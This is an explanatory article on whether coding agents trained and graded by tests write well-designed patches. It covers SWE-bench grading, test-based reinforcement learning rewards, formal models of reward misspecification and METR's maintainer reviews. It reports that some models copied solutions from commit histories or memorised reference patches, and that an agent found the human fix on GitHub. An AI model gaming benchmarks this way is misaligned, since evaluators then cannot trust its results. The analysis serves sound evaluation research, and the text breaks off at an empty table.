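# Design and architecture quality of software agents' patches that pass their tests

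## How software agents' patches are graded and rewarded by tests

A software agent is a large language model connected to tools for searching a project's files, editing them and running commands. Developers give agents bug reports and feature requests, and the agents return changed code. Researchers mostly score that code by running the project's automated tests on it, and several groups also use the test results to train agents by reinforcement learning. Tests check what code does but very little of how it is structured, which matters to the people who will later read, reuse and change it. A change can therefore pass its tests and still be badly designed.

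### Issues, patches and code review

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a set of files with a record of their changes. A user who finds a fault or wants a feature opens an issue, a written description of the problem. Someone then writes a patch, a set of changes to the files, and submits it for review as a pull request. The maintainers, who decide what to merge into the project, read the patch in a step called code review. They often ask for changes before merging or rejecting it.

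In an invented example, a small accounting program has a shared helper function, `parse_date`, which turns text such as "2026-03-07" into a date. The invoice import, the payroll page and the yearly report all call it. The helper reads the month and day from fixed character positions, so the import crashes when a supplier sends an invoice dated "2026-3-7", without the zeros. A user opens an issue about the crash.

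Two patches would fix the crash. The helper patch rewrites `parse_date` to split the text at the hyphens, wherever they fall. The copy patch leaves `parse_date` unchanged and adds a corrected copy of it to the file that imports invoices. Payroll and the yearly report take their dates from the program's own calendar, which always writes leading zeros, so today no user could tell which patch the project had merged.

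The difference shows some months later, when the maintainers decide to accept dates written with slashes. A developer adds a line to `parse_date`, runs the tests and considers the job done. If the project merged the helper patch, the invoice import now accepts slashes too. If it merged the copy patch, the import still uses its own parser, which the developer had no reason to check. That parser expects hyphens, so the import crashes on "2026/3/7".

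Design quality is how well code is structured for the people who must read, reuse and change it, which is separate from whether it works now. A maintainer reviewing the copy patch would probably ask its author to move the correction into the helper. A design constraint is a project's rule or preference about how a change should be built, such as "parse dates only in the shared helper." Many projects don't write these rules down, and newcomers learn them in code review.

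### How a merged fix becomes a benchmark task

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023 and built its tasks from project history. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), they collected merged pull requests and the issues belonging to them, and kept only the pull requests that also changed the project's tests. Each task starts from the repository as it stood before the merge.

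In the accounting program, the maintainers might have merged the helper patch along with a new test that imports an invoice dated "2026-3-7" and checks the resulting date. The agent would receive the old repository and the text of the issue. The new test would stay hidden, and so would the reference patch, meaning the human-written fix that the maintainers actually merged. (Benchmark papers often call it the gold or golden patch.)

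Once the agent has finished, the grader applies its patch and runs the task tests, which come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new. The invoice test is one of these. Pass-to-pass tests succeeded before the change and must go on succeeding, as the existing tests of the payroll page would. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, write the rule formally. Let U be the set of all task tests, and let V(C′, u) be 1 if test u passes on the changed code C′ and 0 if it fails. Then

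Resolved = 1 if the sum of V(C′, u) over all u in U equals |U|, and 0 otherwise.

A patch that passes 40 of 41 tests scores the same as no patch at all. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Both date patches count as resolved because the hidden test goes through the invoice import. If the maintainers had written a test that calls `parse_date` directly, the copy patch would have failed. So a test can occasionally catch a design fault, depending on which function it calls.

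METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that such tests are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review. It adds that many goals, such as good documentation, are hard to express as tests.

Most scores in current use come from two descendants of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a set of 500 Python tasks that human reviewers selected from the original benchmark. Brand and Denain report that experienced engineers could complete about 90% of these tasks in under an hour, and that the reference patches for tasks of 15 minutes to an hour change 14 lines on average. In patches this small, design mostly comes down to where a few lines go and whether they reuse existing code. SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has larger changes. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench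 Pro*.

### What can be wrong with a patch that passes

Complaints about agents' code often run together faults that have different causes and different remedies.

A patch can be wrong on inputs that the task's tests don't cover. Suppose an agent fixes the date bug by adding a special case for text of exactly eight characters. The hidden test passes because its date, "2026-3-7", has eight characters, but the import still crashes on "2026-3-17", which has nine.

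Another patch might break other code. Suppose the agent changes `parse_date` to return a date with a time of day attached. Invoices import correctly, but the payroll page compares the result with a plain date and stops with an error. Pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch this, but only work if the grader runs them. Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' whole test suites and found that some model-written patches had broken code elsewhere.

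The copy patch gives the right answer on every date the program receives today and breaks nothing, so only a test of the code's structure would expose it. More ordinary tests would expose the eight-character special case and the payroll crash. In a review exercise that METR (2026) ran, maintainers said they would not merge many passing patches, but the total alone does not show which of these faults they had found.

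Well-designed patches can also fail tests. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research institute's own runs of the benchmark, explains that its prompt forbids the model to modify the tests because the grader will use the original ones regardless. An agent that reorganises code sensibly, for instance by renaming a method, can fail because those tests still use the old name.

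### Errors in the tests themselves

All of this assumes that the task tests are at least sound judges of behaviour. For both benchmarks that is now in serious doubt.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audits SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark the company created in 2024. The audit covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material defects in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked functionality that was not in the task description.

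One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The merged pull request introduced a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name even though the issue text does not mention it. An agent could do everything the issue asked and still fail when the tests try to import that function. A wide case comes from the mathematics library sympy, where the merged pull request addressed three issues about one function. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description covers only one.

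The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which it picked because its model kept failing them. The 82 flawed problems it found are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the other 362 were not audited. Even 16% is above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct patches, but a poor way to find tests that accept bad ones.

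The February audit also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the reference patch or verbatim details of the problem for at least some tasks, which means those tasks were in the models' training data. A model that has memorised the merged fix may reproduce its structure as well as its behaviour, so its patches would look better designed on SWE-bench Verified than on code outside its training data.

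OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice after a second audit in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI ran an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Investigator agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate campaign, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were classed as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

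This time, some tests were overly strict, as in the `get_annotation` case, and others had low coverage, meaning they checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% in the agents' review, so its true extent is uncertain. Frontier models had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months, and if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed a fair number of broken ones. It could have done so because of low coverage or by copying solutions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

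OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming its models' failures on bad tests, but the low-coverage finding goes against that interest. OpenAI's explanation for both kinds of error is also plausible. Contributors write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, in the middle of a long conversation with the maintainers, and not to distinguish every correct solution from every incorrect one.

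### Test results as a training reward

Tests can be used to score a finished agent, which affects what people believe about it, or to train an agent, which affects what it does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour in the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A test-based reward depends only on whether the tests pass.

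The Agentica team and the company Together AI trained DeepSWE-Preview from the open model Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning alone, on about 4,500 tasks from real repositories. According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an attempt receives a reward of 1 if its patch passes every test in a selected sample of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Nothing else affects the reward. Training with this reward raised the model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42% in 200 steps.

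Song and colleagues use the same rule in SWE-Master, with an adjustment for agents that never submit a patch. Early in training, about a fifth of attempts ran out of budget while the agent was still writing and rerunning its own tests, and roughly 24% of these unfinished attempts already contained a working fix. They therefore submit the patch for the agent and give half the reward if it passes. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model learns by imitating recorded attempts by two other models, and Song and colleagues discard every attempt that failed its tests.

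SWE-Master runs four attempts at each task and credits each attempt with its own reward minus the average reward of the other three. Suppose that one attempt at the date task produces the helper patch, one produces the copy patch and two fail, with all four submitted on time. The helper and copy patches each get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while each failure gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Training then pushes the model away from the failures and towards both passing patches with equal credit.

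A finer-grained reward need not change this. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the all-or-nothing rule a standard recipe for training software agents, but they look for a more informative reward because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In their experiments, performance soon collapsed when the reward was simply the fraction of tests passed. Most task tests are pass-to-pass tests, so an agent can get most of that reward by leaving the existing behaviour alone. Their own method gives more weight to the tests that fewer kinds of patch pass, and it raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 34.6% under the binary reward to 38.3%. This reward still depends only on behaviour, so the helper patch and the copy patch, which pass exactly the same tests, would get the same reward.

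The developers of most commercial models do not publish training recipes like these, and Song and colleagues give that secrecy as a reason for releasing their own pipeline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers out of 100 on their overall transparency, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, with training data and computing power among the most opaque subjects.

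The little that vendors publish suggests that some of them reward more than passing tests. OpenAI (2025) says it trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent, by reinforcement learning to match human style and pull-request preferences and to run tests until they pass, but its description gives no reward rule. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, October 2025), an announcement from the agent company Cognition, lists three graders: ordinary tests, written rubrics for code quality, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a browser. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither gives enough detail to work out how much weight the tests carried. Explaining a commercial agent's clumsy patch by saying that the model "was trained on tests" is therefore usually an inference, whereas the rewards for DeepSWE-Preview and SWE-Master are published.

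## What a reward based only on tests can select for

A test-based reward gives every passing patch the same value, so it doesn't measure differences in design among them. Training on this reward doesn't necessarily make code worse. The effect depends on the code the agent wrote before training, the training algorithm, and above all whether good design makes a patch more or less likely to pass.

### Three patches and one training step

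Suppose an agent has only three possible patches for the date bug in the accounting program. It writes the helper patch with probability 0.3, the copy patch with probability 0.5 and one that fails with probability 0.2. The mean reward J is then 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

J can't exceed 1, and the agent reaches 1 once it stops writing the failing patch, whether it then always corrects the helper, always copies, or does some of each. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, for pass/fail rewards in general, any policy that produces only correct outputs is optimal, however it spreads probability over them.

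Which of these end points the agent reaches depends on the steps that training takes. In a simplified model, each whole patch has a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k). Raising one logit raises that patch's probability and lowers the others in proportion, so ∂p_i/∂z_i = p_i(1 − p_i), and ∂p_k/∂z_i = −p_k p_i for every other patch k. Multiplying each of these changes by the patch's reward r and adding them up gives the gradient of the mean reward:

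∂J/∂z_i = p_i(r_i − J).

A training step moves each logit by this amount times a step size. With a step size of 1:

| Patch | Probability before | Reward | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper patch | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06 | 0.306 |
| Copy patch | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10 | 0.531 |
| Failing patch | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 | 0.164 |

Both kinds of passing patch become more likely, but the ratio of helper patches to copy patches falls from 0.60 to about 0.58. Each passing attempt earns the same credit, as in SWE-Master's groups of four, but the agent writes copy patches more often, so they receive more of the total credit.

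One step changes little, but if training follows the same gradient in small steps until only 2% of attempts fail, the ratio drops to about 0.34. The helper patch's probability first rises slightly to 0.31, because it gains part of the failing patch's share, and then falls to about 0.25. The agent then passes the tests almost every time but writes the better-designed patch less often than before training.

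Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general rule in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The log ratio of the probabilities of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate p_i(r_i − J) − p_j(r_j − J), so when their rewards are equal and above the average, J, the more likely outcome gains. They conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable. In the date example, though, the drift slows as failures become rare, because r − J shrinks towards zero for both passing patches. Once the agent always passes, the reward no longer changes its mixture of designs, so how lopsided the mixture becomes depends on how long the agent goes on failing.

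Real training also uses a handful of sampled attempts instead of exact probabilities, and sampling adds its own drift. Lochab and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy environment with three correct outputs, using GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Training concentrated probability on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all three started out equally likely, chance decided which one took over. Rare designs can drop out because training can't reinforce a patch that the agent never writes. A design that the agent produces once in a hundred attempts appears in only about 4% of groups of four.

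### Adding a penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training recipes subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the trained model's probability of output y and π₀(y) is the starting model's. It is zero when the two models agree. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

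where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), which keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

The optimal π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Both passing patches have r = 1, so the optimum multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio of helper to copy stays at 0.60. With β = 0.5, the final probabilities are 0.363 for the helper patch, 0.605 for the copy patch and 0.033 for the failing patch.

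As β shrinks towards zero, the failures disappear and the probabilities of the two passing patches approach 0.375 and 0.625. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model, because it is the starting model with its invalid outputs removed. Sampling patches from the untrained agent and discarding the failures would give the same mixture, so in this ideal case reinforcement learning on tests does no more for design than a simple filter would.

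The KL penalty also can't help an uncommon good design catch up. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that when two outputs earn equal rewards, weakening the penalty doesn't make the rarer one more likely relative to the more common one. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a "reinforcement bias" in which correct answers gain probability in proportion to their starting probability. Such gains leave the ratio between correct answers unchanged. In the example with β = 0.5, the helper patch gains 0.063 and the copy patch gains 0.105, again a ratio of 0.60 to 1.

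Sinha and colleagues write that their rule holds regardless of KL penalties so long as the objective remains expected return. But adding a KL penalty changes that objective, and the new optimum keeps the starting ratio between designs. Practical training may not reach that optimum. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the filtered mixture exactly, a very small β favours concentrating on a few valid outputs. He also notes that some recent recipes drop the penalty. Training may therefore preserve the starting ratio or, in the worse case, amplify the more common design.

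### Shared parameters

Giving each patch its own logit is a large simplification. A language model computes the probabilities of all patches from the same parameters, so rewarding one patch also changes the probabilities of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) approximates this effect for small updates. If U_i is the gradient of the log-probability of attempt i, then reinforcing attempt j with credit A_j and learning rate η changes the log-probability of attempt i by approximately η A_j (U_i · U_j). The dot product measures how strongly the two attempts are coupled.

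Huang and colleagues measured this coupling on correct solutions to mathematics problems by the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Solutions that used the same method were strongly coupled, while those that used different methods were weakly or negatively coupled. If the same holds for code, training reinforces ways of working as well as individual patches. Rewarding a patch that copies a function could then lead the agent to copy other functions it would otherwise have reused, perhaps even in other projects. Extending the result to code and to other projects is conjecture, because each comparison was between solutions to the same mathematics problem.

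Methods that preserve variety among correct solutions don't favor the better-designed ones. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty that spreads probability evenly over correct solutions, and Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of the outcome. For the date bug, either method would push toward equal numbers of helper and copy patches. That is better than 0.60 to 1, but only because there happen to be two passing patches. If the program allowed one clean fix and nine clumsy ones, an even spread would give the clean fix a tenth of the probability.

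### How design quality can be related to passing

In the worked example, both designs pass every time. In practice, an agent chooses an approach, and approaches can differ in how often they pass. The approach that tests select for then depends on whether the better-designed one passes more often than the other, less often or equally often.

If quality is unrelated to passing, the agent's starting habits persist or get stronger. This can favour good design. For example, if an agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for the helper patch and 0.3 for the copy patch, one step of the unpenalised training raises the ratio of helper to copy from 1.67 to 1.73. When such an agent writes clumsy code, it probably does so because of the code it learned to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

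If quality makes a patch more likely to pass, the reward selects for quality indirectly. Suppose that three screens of the accounting program crash on short dates, and that an agent which copies the parser sometimes forgets to correct one of them. Attempts at the helper patch pass 95% of the time, attempts at copying pass 70% of the time, and the remaining fifth of attempts never pass. The average pass rate J is then 0.635. The logit rises by 0.095 for the helper patch and 0.033 for copying, and the ratio of helper patches to copies rises from 0.60 to 0.64. A smaller advantage may not be enough at first. With pass rates of 85% and 80%, the logits rise by 0.059 and 0.073, so the ratio falls, because copying is more common to begin with. If training continues in small steps, the ratio falls to about 0.58 and starts to rise once J passes about 0.73. The rarer the helper patch is at the start,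 the higher J must be before the ratio starts to rise, and an agent learning from few samples may have stopped writing the helper patch by then.

A test-based reward steadily works against an agent's existing good design habits only when those habits make its patches less likely to pass. For example, changing a shared helper can break the payroll page and the yearly report, whereas adding a separate copy leaves the code they use unchanged. The copy is therefore safer when the reward requires every test to pass. Renaming a badly named method is similarly risky if the hidden tests still call it by its old name.

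A reward based only on tests may also select for some aspects of good design and against others. A small patch has fewer places to go wrong, so keeping patches small could help an agent pass. But an agent that can't see the tests may add branches for every date format it can think of, in case the tests check for one of them. Those branches can raise the pass rate but give maintainers more code to read.

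### The multitask model

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses the case where measured and unmeasured work compete. It discusses the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared that they would drill the basic skills in the exams and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well.

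In their model, an agent divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The principal, who employs the agent, pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. The agent bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂), which rises ever more steeply, and chooses the efforts that maximise αt₁ − C(t₁, t₂). At the best choice, an extra unit of measured work costs the agent exactly α, and an extra unit of unmeasured work costs nothing. Writing C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ for the second derivatives of the cost, a small increase in α changes the unmeasured effort at the rate

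dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

The denominator is positive, so the sign of the effect depends on C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes: work on one makes work on the other more costly, and a larger bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and a larger bonus increases effort on both. When measurement is free of noise, the best bonus is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the principal's marginal benefits from effort on each task. The best bonus is therefore smaller when the tasks are substitutes and larger when they are complements.

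Holmstrom and Milgrom model a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is indispensable. The contractor cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between measured and unmeasured work, and will do some work without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all effort away from the unmeasured work, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. The proof depends on all of these assumptions, and they don't claim that rewarding measured work always harms unmeasured work.

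Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. In their version, effort on each kind of quality has diminishing returns, and total effort is limited. The agent's behaviour reflects partly the evaluation and partly what the designer wants. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into unevaluated kinds of quality than the ideal allocation would, and that under further conditions it puts in less. They present this as inevitable for any optimised agent.

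For code, that conclusion is too strong. Their main result assumes that effort on one kind of quality does nothing for another, so better design could not make the helper patch more reliable, and the two must compete for the same budget. The result also compares the agent's allocation with an ideal one, and an agent can fall short of that ideal while still writing better code than it did before training.

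### The theorem on incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad outcomes can get when a machine's objective is incomplete. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a person cares about all of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. The machine's objective, called the proxy, always increases with the attributes it includes and ignores the rest, and the machine optimises it as far as the constraint allows.

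Their first theorem says that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and score better. For example, let reliability a and design d be non-negative numbers with a² + d² ≤ 100, and let their value to the maintainers be a + d. A program with a = 6 and d = 8 is worth 14. Maximising a alone leads to a = 10 and d = 0, which is worth 10.

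Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that reaching the minimum need not be harmful in itself. Their second theorem gives conditions under which full optimisation lowers the person's utility without limit. The conditions are, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

A test-based reward for code doesn't fit these assumptions well. The theorems require a proxy that keeps increasing with the attributes it includes, but a patch that passes all 41 of its tests can't score higher by sacrificing more design. Some pressure to sacrifice design remains while the agent's chance of passing is below 1, and it fades as that chance approaches 1. The theorems also describe optimisation carried to its limit, whereas DeepSWE-Preview's published improvement came in 200 training steps. The condition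 that design quality can fall very low does seem realistic, because extremely badly organised code can still pass its tests.

The paper's two remedies transfer more easily to software agents. The first is to have the machine hold constant the attributes that the proxy omits. If it can, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. A KL penalty does something loosely similar by keeping the agent close to its earlier behavior, though it preserves bad habits as well as good ones. The second remedy is for people to keep revising the proxy as the machine works.

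### Whether effort is scarce and quality competes with passing

The multitask argument depends on effort being scarce. A teacher has limited hours and gets tired. A software agent's effort consists of searching, reading, editing and running code, and the reward for DeepSWE-Preview isn't reduced for extra steps. The agent does face a limit on the length of an attempt, and SWE-Master's training gives only half the reward to a passing patch that the agent has not submitted by then. But a shortage of steps is a poor explanation when an agent submits a duplicated function with much of its budget unused, because it could have searched for the existing function without lowering its reward.

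Quality and passing must also compete, and the date bug suggests that they do so only at some points. To find out why the import crashes, the agent has to follow the error into `parse_date`, which is the function it should correct, and correcting it takes less code than writing a new parser. Understanding the program therefore helps with both quality and passing. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an agent that copies the parser may be far from the resource constraint, because it could improve the design without giving up any reliability. Quality and passing compete later, when the agent decides whether to change code that other pages rely on. Running the existing tests could show that the change is safe, but it takes further steps, and copying the parser avoids the need to check.

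So neither assumption holds for code in general. Passing tests and good design plausibly compete when an agent changes a widely used function or nears its step limit. Competition is much less plausible when the agent simply fails to reuse a helper it has already read. The economic models show what would follow if tests and design conflicted, but can't establish that such a conflict exists.

### Predictions that data could refute

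If quality is mostly unrelated to passing, then patches that pass should be designed about as well as patches for the same task that fail. The comparison has to be within tasks because a hard task can lower both the pass rate and the design quality. A strong positive association between passing and quality would mean that tests already select for quality, and a strong negative one would support the competition explanation. Measuring design quality before and after training would help further distinguish the explanations. If agents that initially wrote mostly clean code got worse at design, competition would explain the decline much better than inherited habits would.

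Changing the reward should also change design quality. If the helper patch earns 1.2 and the copy patch still earns 1, the ratio of helper to copy patches at the KL optimum with β = 0.1 rises from 0.60 to 4.4, a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A small bonus can therefore have a large effect, provided that the agent sometimes writes the better patch and the grader recognises it. If experiments met both conditions and changing the reward still didn't improve design, the main reason for poor design could not be that tests don't distinguish good design from bad.

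Finally, tests should begin to select for quality when agents have to build on their own code. Suppose an agent fixes the date bug, later adds support for dates with slashes, and is rewarded only if both changes pass. Suppose also that the second change succeeds 90% of the time after the helper patch but 50% of the time after the copy patch, because the agent often overlooks the second parser. J is then 0.52. In one step, the helper patch's logit rises by 0.114, the copy patch's falls by 0.01, and the ratio climbs from 0.60 to 0.68, although the reward still depends only on test results. SWE-bench can't create this pressure, because each of its tasks starts from the maintainers' repository rather than from the agent's own earlier patch. The prediction fails if agents extend duplicated code as successfully as clean code, because then even a long series of tests wouldn't favor the helper patch.

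## What maintainers say when they review test-passing patches

People who know what a project expects can read agents' test-passing patches and judge how well they are designed. METR has published two such reviews, the first by its own staff and the second by active maintainers.

### Fifteen patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, or 1.3 hours on average. The agent did not see the tests that the human authors had written, and it passed them in 38% of its attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 points either way. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent found the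 human fix on GitHub.

The researchers picked one attempt per issue at random and read 15 of the patches, leaving out three for lack of time. They called a patch mergeable if it had none of five kinds of fault. None of the 15 qualified, although four had passed all the tests.

| Fault | 4 passing patches | 11 failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 100% | 91% |
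| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 75% | 89% |
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other code-quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Linting is an automatic check for style violations and common mistakes. Three of the four passing patches had linting problems, even though the prompt told the agent to run any linting steps in the project. The last row comes closest to design quality, since it covers code that is verbose, brittle or hard to read and maintain. Two of the four passing patches and seven of the 11 failing ones had such problems.

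If design quality were unrelated to passing, the two columns should look alike outside the first row, and they roughly do. METR also notes the lack of major differences. But with only four passing patches, a different verdict on one of them would change the 50% to 25% or 75%. The two groups also come from different issues, and a comparison of patches for the same task could separate the explanations better.

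METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 patches mergeable, and 26 minutes for one of the four that passed. That is about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole job. METR based these estimates on comparing each patch with the human one, and describes them as very rough.

Repair time is also a poor guide to design quality. One stdlib patch had no code-quality problem but needed an estimated 30 minutes of work on its tests, documentation and formatting. A short, clean patch to hypothesis failed two tests because it ignored settings that users can register, and METR estimated the repair would take 20 minutes. A patch with a much clearer design fault needed only 15 minutes.

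### The same function written twice

The 15-minute patch adds a standard library function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting grapheme clusters, which readers see as single characters. A family-of-four emoji is one cluster, although a computer stores it as several characters. The two versions work as follows.

| Step | Human version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Check the input | Returns an empty text if the input is empty | Checks the type of all three arguments and raises an error if one is wrong |
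| Count the clusters | Calls the library's existing `numGraphemeClusters` function | Adds a new helper, `findAllBreaks`, which records every boundary between clusters, and counts those |
| Cut out the piece | Walks through the text, collects the clusters in the requested range and stops at its end | Looks up the two boundaries and cuts once |

The human authors had written 26 test cases, and METR judged the two versions functionally identical. It criticized the agent's version for being longer, repeating type checks unnecessarily and not using `numGraphemeClusters`. The agent's version resembles the copy patch in the accounting program because it leaves the library with two places that count clusters.

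The duplication is milder than in the date example, though. The agent's helper records each boundary's position, which its final step needs, while `numGraphemeClusters` only returns a count. Both versions also call the same library function to find the next boundary, so a fix to that function would reach both. A maintainer might reasonably ask for the shorter version, but this code is unlikely to cause much trouble later.

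The two projects are large and mature, and METR points out that many other projects have lower standards. The agent was also basic, with little work put into its prompt.

### Active maintainers review five models

The second study, which METR published in March 2026, replaced the staff reviewers with four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed agents' patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI had produced the patches by running five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

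The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches. 265 had passed the task tests, and the other 31 were included to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests had done so for one of the 27 issues involved. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects from before the original fix. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

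METR didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. It also mixed in 47 reference patches, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

That figure makes the agents' raw acceptance rates hard to interpret, because a reviewer who turns down a third of the merged fixes would probably turn down some equally good agent patches. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so the reference patches score 100% and a model whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of tasks scores 50%. A patch that fails the task tests counts as rejected.

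On average, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their resolve rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps also determine the averages behind them. Let G be the average resolve rate and M the average raw acceptance rate. Then

G − M = 34.9 and G − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M/0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and G is about 57.6. The agents passed the tests on about 58 of every 100 tasks, and the maintainers accepted the patches for about 23.

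The maintainers accepted about 39% of passing patches, compared with 68% of the human fixes, a ratio of 0.58. After the adjustment, about 42% of passing patches fall short, which METR summarizes as "roughly half". LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, reported that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, a range that fits the unadjusted rates.

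The 68% is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A simple 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, so its existence is much more certain than its exact size.

Some of the raw gap also comes from patches that were nearly ready. The maintainers rated the average reference patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so their objections to human code were often minor. When METR counted patches rated above 80% as successful, the raw gap fell by almost a third, from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

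### Why the maintainers rejected passing patches

The main reasons for rejection closely match the faults in the date example. "Core functionality" means the patch doesn't correctly resolve the issue, as with the special case for eight-character dates. "Breaks other code" would cover the patch that crashed the payroll page. "Code quality" covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards, and a maintainer would put the copy patch there. METR also had a small category for rejections without a recorded reason.

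All of these count towards the gap, so the figure "roughly half would not be merged" does not measure design quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026) stresses that many rejections were for basic functional errors.

Even the code-quality category is only a rough count of badly designed patches. It includes style problems such as naming and formatting, which would inflate the count. But each rejection is assigned only one main reason, so a patch that duplicates a function and also fails to fix the bug would probably go under core functionality, and its design fault would not be counted.

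The comparison between models is more informative. The table gives each model's number of passing patches and two estimates of its time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human would work on it, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
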